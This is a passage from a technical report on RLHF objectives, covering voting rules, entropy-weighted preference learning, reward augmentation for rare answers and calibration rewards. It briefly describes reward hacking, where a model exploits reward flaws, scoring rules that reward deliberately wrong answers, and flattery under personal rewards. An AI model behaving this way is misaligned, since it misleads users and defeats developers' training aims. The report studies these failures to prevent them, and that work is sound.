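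Sparse data makes these problems harder to detect. If a user chooses the answer with caveats in six out of ten comparisons, their true rate could plausibly be from 26% to 88%. Methods that use data from similar users can narrow this range, but they may treat an unusual person as a typical member of the nearest group. Their estimates are therefore least reliable for unusual people, whom personalisation is supposed to help most.

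Gârbacea treats preferences for acknowledged uncertainty and for confident assertions as equally legitimate. That seems right for wording, since one user may like "probably" and another "about 70% likely". But a user's taste can't change how likely a claim is to be true. If a rise in the minimum wage has a 70% chance of reducing employment, every user should get that estimate, including those who always choose confident answers. A developer can test this by asking the same factual question on behalf of users with opposite preference histories and checking that the stated probabilities agree.

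Somebody also has to decide what users can't choose for themselves. A rule that every open answer must mention all four policies protects users from isolation, but a user who wants only one mentioned may see it as an imposition. Personalisation can't settle that disagreement, because the limits apply to everyone. The developer still needs a shared rule for setting the limits, and should publish them and explain how it chose them.

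For the economic policy assistant specified earlier, personal rewards make sense for length, tone and technical detail, but the factual estimates and the list of policies should be the same for everyone. A survey threshold is a simpler way to choose that list than any of these voting rules. The developer can then ask raters which of the complete answers explains the policies best.

### Which rule suits which aim

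| Aim | Suitable rule | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer that few people strongly dislike | Borda count, as in ordinary RLHF | Votes on a carefully chosen set of answers | The winner can change when other answers enter or leave the set |
| One default that a majority prefers to every rival | Nash learning with a weak penalty | A preference model for pairs of answers | A minority of 49% can get nothing |
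| High average satisfaction | Nash learning, or RLHF with clipped rewards and matching comparisons | Preferably ratings or best-of-three choices as well as pairs | Votes understate strong preferences |
| No group served very badly | MaxMin-RLHF, or SharedRep-RLHF if the group is small | Rater codes and rewards on a comparable scale | A tiny group can have a large influence, and exaggeration pays |
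| Each view at its share of the population | Proportional rule | First choices, ideally asked for directly | Preserves careless votes and ignores second choices |
| Several views in front of every user | Separate rewards, with one answer shown from each | Enough votes to identify the main positions | Small positions may not get a reward model |
| Style that suits each user | Personal rewards within shared limits | Some comparisons from each user | Flattery, if the reward also covers opinions |
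| A collective decision that outsiders can inspect | Jury of personal rewards with a published voting rule | A representative jury and varied answers | The same minority may lose every vote |

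## Changing the training objective

The voting rules above change how a developer uses raters' choices. A developer can instead change what training maximises. One way is to add an incentive for the model to keep giving less popular answers. Another is to reward the model for stating a confidence that matches how often it is right. The two methods solve different problems, because a model could express many views and still sound too sure of every factual claim.

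### A separate weight for variety

To stop β from controlling both variety and closeness to the reference model, Slocum and colleagues propose Soft Preference Learning, which gives each its own weight:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]+\alpha H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy and α is the weight on variety. The cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the average of $-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the policy's answers, so it is high when the policy gives answers that the reference model rarely gives. If α equals β, the two terms combine into the ordinary KL penalty. The best policy is

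$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}$$

Suppose a share $p$ of raters prefers answer A to answer B. The trained model's odds of giving A rather than B are then the reference model's odds raised to the power β/α, multiplied by $\big(p/(1-p)\big)^{1/\alpha}$. At α = 1 the exponent on the vote odds falls to 1, so an 80/20 vote produces an 80/20 split if the reference model gives both answers equally often. If the reference model gives one answer more often, that still shifts the split, but only weakly at β = 0.1.

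The table applies this formula to two cases from the section on optimisation.

| Setting | Answer that 20% of raters prefer, starting at 50% | Answer that 60% of raters prefer, starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1, β = 0.1 (ordinary RLHF) | 0.0001% | 37% |
| α = 0.2, β = 0.1 | 0.1% | 43% |
| α = 0.5, β = 0.1 | 5.9% | 47% |
| α = 1, β = 0.1 | 20% | 49% |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 20% | 60% |

Using two weights improves both cases at once, which no single value of β could do. The formula extends to more than two answers if one set of rewards explains all the votes. For example, the reference model recommended tax cuts in 40% of its answers, the minimum wage in 30%, and job training and a basic income in 15% each. At α = 1 and β = 0.1, the target is 56% for the minimum wage, 19% for job training, 14% for a basic income and 11% for tax cuts, which is very close to the survey.

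The method also has a DPO version, which needs no separate reward model. This version multiplies the policy's log-odds between the chosen and rejected answers by α and the reference model's log-odds by β.

The ratio α/β acts as a temperature on whole answers. Ordinary temperature flattens the distribution over each token separately, so a long answer has hundreds of chances to include a nonsensical token. Flattening the distribution over whole answers keeps them in the same order of probability.

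### Results on chat, mathematics and calibration

Slocum and colleagues trained a Mistral 7B chat model on HH-RLHF with β = 0.1 and values of α from 0.1 to 1.1. They sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and paired each of three diversity measures with each of three quality measures. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature in all nine pairings, and in six it beat every sampling method they tried, including top-p. When asked twice for a story about a doctor, the DPO model named her Amelia both times, while the Soft Preference Learning model named her Alanna in one story and Emma in the other. High values of α made answers worse but never mostly nonsensical, unlike high ordinary temperatures.

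In mathematics, the researchers counted a problem as solved if any of several attempts was correct. These results are for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with α = 0.11 and β = 0.1.

| Difficulty | One attempt, DPO | One attempt, new method | 128 attempts, DPO | 128 attempts, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 34.2% | 24.3% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Medium | 9.0% | 5.8% | 85.3% | 81.1% |
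| Hard | 1.4% | 1.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

Variety helped when the problem was hard and the model had many tries, but it leaves someone who asks an easy question once considerably worse off. The gain on hard problems also came at an α far below 1, the value that proportionality requires, and it depended on the sampling method. With min-p sampling, which drops tokens much less probable than the most probable one, DPO did best on hard GSM8K problems and the new method did best on MATH, a harder set.

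The researchers measured calibration using the probabilities that models gave to the options in two multiple-choice tests. DPO made the models less well calibrated than they were before preference training. Higher values of α reduced the calibration error, eventually below its original level, while the accuracy of their answers stayed about the same. This helps developers who can read the probabilities, but users only see text, and the tests don't show whether the models wrote "probably" more often.

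### Matching the reward model's preferences

Xiao and colleagues reach a similar objective by working backwards from the result they want, which is for each answer's probability to be proportional to $e^{r}$, so that the model's preferences match the reward model's. Suppose training gives each answer a bonus $R(\pi)$ that depends on its probability $\pi$.

1. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total, so $r+R(\pi)+\pi R'(\pi)$ must be the same for all answers.
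2. If the probabilities match the rewards, then $r=\log\pi$ plus a constant. Substituting this gives

$$\frac{d}{d\pi}\big[\pi R(\pi)\big]=-\log\pi+\text{constant}$$

3. Integrating both sides gives

$$R(\pi)=-\log\pi+C_1+\frac{C_2}{\pi}$$

The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ don't affect which policy is best, and the average of $-\log\pi$ is the entropy. Preference-matching RLHF therefore corresponds to the last row of the earlier table, with α = 1 and β = 0.

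The proof assumes that the network can represent any distribution and that training finds the best one. The result matches people's preferences, and not just the reward model's, only if the rewards also predict raters' choices correctly. Xiao and colleagues want this matching only for questions without a single correct answer.

In practice, a small model trained with the plain method, OPT-1.3B, stopped producing readable text. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable each token is, reached about 2,344, compared with 7 under ordinary RLHF. OPT chooses each token from a vocabulary of 50,272, and nearly all possible sequences are gibberish. Without a reference model, only the reward model can exclude them, and it never learned to score such text.

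Their remedy uses the reference model as a filter. Answers with a probability of at least τ under the reference model get the entropy bonus, and the rest get the usual KL penalty. Within the first group, the probabilities match the rewards exactly. But the filter can bring back the problem the method was meant to solve. If τ is 10%, the answer that 60% of raters prefer but the reference model gives only 1% of the time falls below the threshold. The target then gives it a probability of only 1.5%, the same as ordinary RLHF at β = 1.

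The researchers measured how far each trained model's preferences between pairs of answers were from the reward model's, where 0 is a perfect match. The distance fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT. The researchers report these as improvements of 29% and 41%, but the figures come from different settings of β. At β = 0.1, the best improvements are 13% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT, and at β = 1 they are about 30% and 24%.

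Other measures are less encouraging. In the Llama run behind the headline figure, answers became more than twice as long, and entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79. Entropy also fell in every other setting, which is odd for a method based on an entropy bonus. The researchers suggest that the filter concentrates the model on answers above the threshold. The thresholds they used, from 0.1 to 0.5, are also puzzling, since hardly any hundred-token answer has a probability as high as 0.1. The code may apply the filter to single tokens, but the proof covers only whole answers.

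### Raising the reward of good but rare answers

GX-Chen and colleagues keep the KL penalty and change the rewards. Under the ordinary objective, two answers $y$ and $z$ are equally likely when $r(y)+\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ equals $r(z)+\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)$. Their method, mode-anchored reward augmentation, makes this true for every good answer. It takes a good answer $z$ that the reference model gives often, called the anchor, and raises the reward of rarer good answers to

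$$r'(y)=r(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Suppose the reference model recommends the minimum wage 90% of the time and tax cuts 1% of the time, and both answers score the same. At β = 0.1, the tax-cut answer needs an extra 0.45 points to become equally likely. Bad answers keep their original rewards, and when there are no good answers, the model stays close to the reference.

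Mode-anchored augmentation requires the model to spread its probability evenly over the correct answers. Ordinary training without a penalty does not, because any spread over those answers earns the same reward. The ordinary objective therefore permits collapse onto one correct answer but doesn't require it, although *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) claims to prove that the best policy puts all its probability on one.

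If all four policies on inequality count as good, each gets 25%, regardless of its support in the survey. To match the survey's proportions, a developer could add $\beta\log(w_y/w_z)$ to the new reward, where $w_y$ is the share of support for the policy being scored and $w_z$ is the share for the anchor policy. For tax cuts, with the minimum wage as the anchor, this lowers the reward by 0.17 points. The adjustment follows from the same formula but isn't part of the published method.

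The developer also has to decide which answers are good. If the developer uses a reward-score threshold and the reward model penalises hedges, hedged answers may fall below the threshold and not benefit from the method. GX-Chen and colleagues report that the method increased diversity without reducing quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules. It worked with either direction of the KL penalty. These results don't show that it preserves minority opinions.

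### What extra variety costs

An incentive for variety preserves bad answers as well as unpopular ones. Suppose a wrong answer scores 2 points below a right one and the reference model gives both equally often. Ordinary RLHF at β = 0.1 would reduce the wrong answer's probability to about two in a billion. With α = 1, it would still appear 12% of the time.

The objective can also increase hedging without linking it to the risk of error. Suppose the reference model hedges in 40% of its answers and hedging lowers the reward by 0.1. If hedged and plain answers are treated as two options, the target at α = 1 and β = 0.05 is 47% hedged answers.

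High entropy can also reflect varied wording rather than varied viewpoints, because entropy is calculated over texts. Suppose half of raters favor the minimum wage and half favor tax cuts, and the model has nine good ways to phrase the first view and one way to phrase the second. If all ten texts have equal rewards, maximizing entropy gives each a 10% probability, so 90% of answers favor the minimum wage. Slocum and colleagues suggest that future work build measures of meaning into the objective.

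In their political test, the researchers collected 32 responses to each of 60 political statements and had GPT-4o mini rate each response from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The ratings varied more at α = 0.2 than with DPO, which is promising, but the researchers didn't compare them with any population's opinions. One sample answer also includes a barely coherent quotation attributed to Frantz Fanon, with a page number.

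Loosening the KL penalty is riskier. *SAGE* (2026) reviews attempts to remove it, reverse its direction or weaken it over time. These changes can widen the range of answers, but they often make training unstable, lower the accuracy of single answers or lead to reward hacking, in which the model exploits flaws in the reward.

Reversing the direction has a limit that a developer can calculate. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that under the forward KL, all answers except the highest-scoring one share at most

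$$\frac{\beta\,(1-q)}{\Delta}$$

where $q$ is the top answer's share under the reference model and $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between its reward and any other. In the earlier hedge example with a gap of 0.5, lowering β from 0.05 to 0.001 would reduce this limit from 4% to 0.08%. Xiao and colleagues add that changing the type of divergence doesn't remove the reference model's own skew.

All of this also assumes that the network can reach these targets. When it can't, Dymetman shows that training weights the rate of valid answers $1/\beta$ times as heavily as closeness to the reference. At β = 0.01, a gain of one percentage point in validity outweighs almost a full unit of extra divergence, so training may still settle on a narrow policy.

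### When the reward favours stated confidence

A more direct way to preserve expressed uncertainty is to correct which answers the training rewards. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) first tested whether reward models prefer confident answers. They took pairs of better and worse answers from a benchmark and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each, with random scores of 7 to 10 for high confidence and 0 to 3 for low.

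One reward model, ArmoRM, preferred the high-confidence version of the same answer 97% of the time when the answer was good and 87% of the time when it was bad. Without confidence scores, it chose the better answer in 92% of pairs. When the better answer had low confidence and the worse one had high confidence, it chose the worse one 59% of the time. A DPO-trained model had a milder bias, preferring high confidence about 60% of the time for both good and bad answers.

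Leng and colleagues then developed two corrections. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on four versions of each pair: the better and the worse answer, each with high and low confidence. (PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm they used.) The loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(y_c,h)-r(y_c,l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(r(y_r,l)-r(y_r,h)\big)$$

where $y_c$ is the answer that raters chose, $y_r$ is the one they rejected, and $h$ and $l$ are high and low confidence. This teaches the reward model to prefer confidence on good answers and doubt on bad ones. After the correction, one reward model's preference for confidence on bad answers fell from 94% to 38%, and its ability to pick the better answer hardly changed.

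The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during training:

$$r=\hat r+w\,(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score of the answer without its confidence line, $\bar r$ is a running average of recent scores, $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, and $w$ is 2. If the average is 1, an answer that scores 3 earns 4.6 with 90% confidence and 1.4 with 10%. An answer that scores −1 earns −2.6 with 90% confidence and 0.6 with 10%.

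### A test of cause

The study compared five versions each of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on six sets of questions, with and without written reasoning, for a total of 24 comparisons. The table shows averages calculated from the published results. AUROC here is the chance that a right answer comes with higher stated confidence than a wrong one.

| Training | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
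| Before reinforcement learning | 0.378 | 0.560 | 56.7% |
| PPO, original reward | 0.362 | 0.555 | 59.4% |
| PPO, original reward, some prompts ask for confidence | 0.388 | 0.533 | 59.2% |
| PPO-M, same prompts, corrected reward model | 0.307 | 0.562 | 59.9% |
| PPO-C, adjusted score | 0.298 | 0.563 | 59.7% |

The third and fourth rows give the clearest evidence about cause because they use the same starting model, prompts and algorithm and differ only in the reward model. Calibration error was lower with the corrected reward model in all 24 comparisons. Accuracy rose by less than a point on average, too little to explain the change. The original reward model therefore caused at least part of the overconfidence.

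Training on the biased reward could leave a model severely overconfident. On school mathematics without written reasoning, the Llama model in the third row was right 10.46% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.8954. Its accuracy and calibration error add up to exactly 1, as they would if the model had claimed full confidence in every answer.

The broader claim that ordinary PPO worsens calibration has weaker support. Calibration error rose in 11 of the 24 comparisons with the model before reinforcement learning and fell in the other 13. The model rarely had to give a confidence score during ordinary PPO training, so the bias had few chances to affect it. Accuracy also improved, which makes a model that always sounds sure less overconfident.

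Retraining the reward model both added data and changed how it scored confidence, so either could have affected the results, and single runs can also differ by chance. The study tested numerical confidence scores that the models were prompted to give, so it doesn't show whether they would say "I'm not sure" in an ordinary conversation. AUROC only returned to about its original level, which means the corrected models lowered their confidence without getting much better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

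A DPO version did better on this last point. It raised Mistral's average AUROC to 0.63, compared with 0.57 for ordinary DPO on the same extra answers, and reduced the average calibration error from 0.28 to 0.22, but the error increased on one set of science questions.

### Paying for accurate confidence

PPO-C's reward adjustment is linear in the stated confidence $s$, so an intermediate value such as 70% is never the best choice. The model does best by stating 1 when its answer is likely to score above average and 0 when it is likely to score below. A proper scoring rule fixes this because its expected value is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right.

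The Brier score is a simple example. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) uses it in a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model states an answer and a confidence $q$, and earns

$$c-(q-c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the answer has a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
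|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |

If a model's chance of being right is $p$, it scores highest on average by reporting $p$ as its confidence. Its average score is then $p^2$, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the first term in the formula, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

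*Beyond Binary Rewards* reports much better calibration with no loss of accuracy, including on kinds of questions that weren't in the training data. Ordinary training on right and wrong answers made calibration worse.

*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses the logarithmic score, which gives $\log q$ for a right answer and $\log(1-q)$ for a wrong one, where $q$ is the model's stated confidence. This penalizes false certainty more heavily than the Brier score does. A wrong answer stated with 99% confidence loses 4.6 points, compared with 0.98 under the Brier score. The method substantially improved calibration, and the improvement carried over to new tasks.

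Adding a point for a right answer to the logarithmic score can reward deliberately wrong answers. A model with a 50% chance of being right that honestly states 50% confidence would average −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score 0. The deliberately wrong answer scores higher on average whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. Keeping the answer fixed and training only the stated confidence avoids this problem.

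### Why scoring rules can't protect contested values

Computing either score requires knowing whether the answer was right. A question of values, such as whether higher pay is worth some lost jobs, has no agreed $c$.

Using the majority's vote as $c$ would make things worse. If 55% of people say yes, then yes always counts as right, and the model gets the highest reward by saying yes with complete confidence. Using one random person's vote instead would teach the model to say 55%, but that is a prediction about people's opinions. A developer can reward accurate statements about how many people hold a view, because the developer can check them against a survey, but those rewards don't determine which views the model should present.

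The corrections by Leng and colleagues don't need known answers, but applying them to contested questions could teach a model to sound doubtful about minority views and certain about popular ones. Suppose the reward model scores an answer about tax cuts 1 point below average because few raters agree with it. PPO-C would subtract another 0.8 points if the model stated the view with 90% confidence and add 0.8 if it stated it with 10%. Developers should therefore limit these corrections to factual claims.

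### Which remedy to try first

No study has compared all these methods, so this order is a judgement based on their drawbacks. The changes that are easiest to reverse come first.

1. Correct the reward model if it fails the hedge test, either by removing the direction for uncertainty or by retraining it on pairs with high and low confidence. The correction has failed if hedges now score properly but still disappear during training. In that case, look for another cause, such as a preference for short answers.
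2. Add a Brier reward on factual questions with known answers. It has failed if calibration error falls but AUROC doesn't rise, since the model has then only become less confident about everything. It has also failed if the model gives accurate percentages on request but still states doubtful claims plainly in ordinary conversation.
3. For open questions, raise the reward of answers that present all the main policies before adding entropy. This has failed if answers name every policy but supporters of one say that the model misrepresents it, or if settled facts start to get two sides.
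4. If the model has to reproduce a survey, raise α in small steps, such as 1.1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2 times β, with β unchanged. Stop if accuracy on single answers falls below the level in the specification. The method has failed if wording varies more but each policy's share of answers stays the same.
5. If the reference model hardly ever expresses a view, raise the reward of good answers that do, using the view's share of many samples and not the probability of each text. Otherwise long answers get a bonus simply for being long: at β = 0.1, twenty extra tokens with a probability of one half each would add 1.4 points. The method has failed if the view returns only as a caricature, or takes a larger share than the survey supports.
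6. Try preference matching without a reference model only where the model picks from a short list of options. In free text, a sharp rise in perplexity means that it has failed.
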